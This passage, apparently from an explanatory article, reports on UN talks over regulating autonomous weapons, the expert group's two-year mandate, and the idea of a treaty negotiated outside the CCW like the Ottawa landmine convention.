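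The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may also recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The experts must now write the instrument rather than just list its possible contents, but the states that blocked a binding mandate in November can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

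Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as countries did for the Ottawa Convention on landmines. The US never ratified that convention, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons might put similar pressure on countries that refuse to join. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for landmines, which inspectors can count, because a software update could allow a drone that waits for approval to attack without it.
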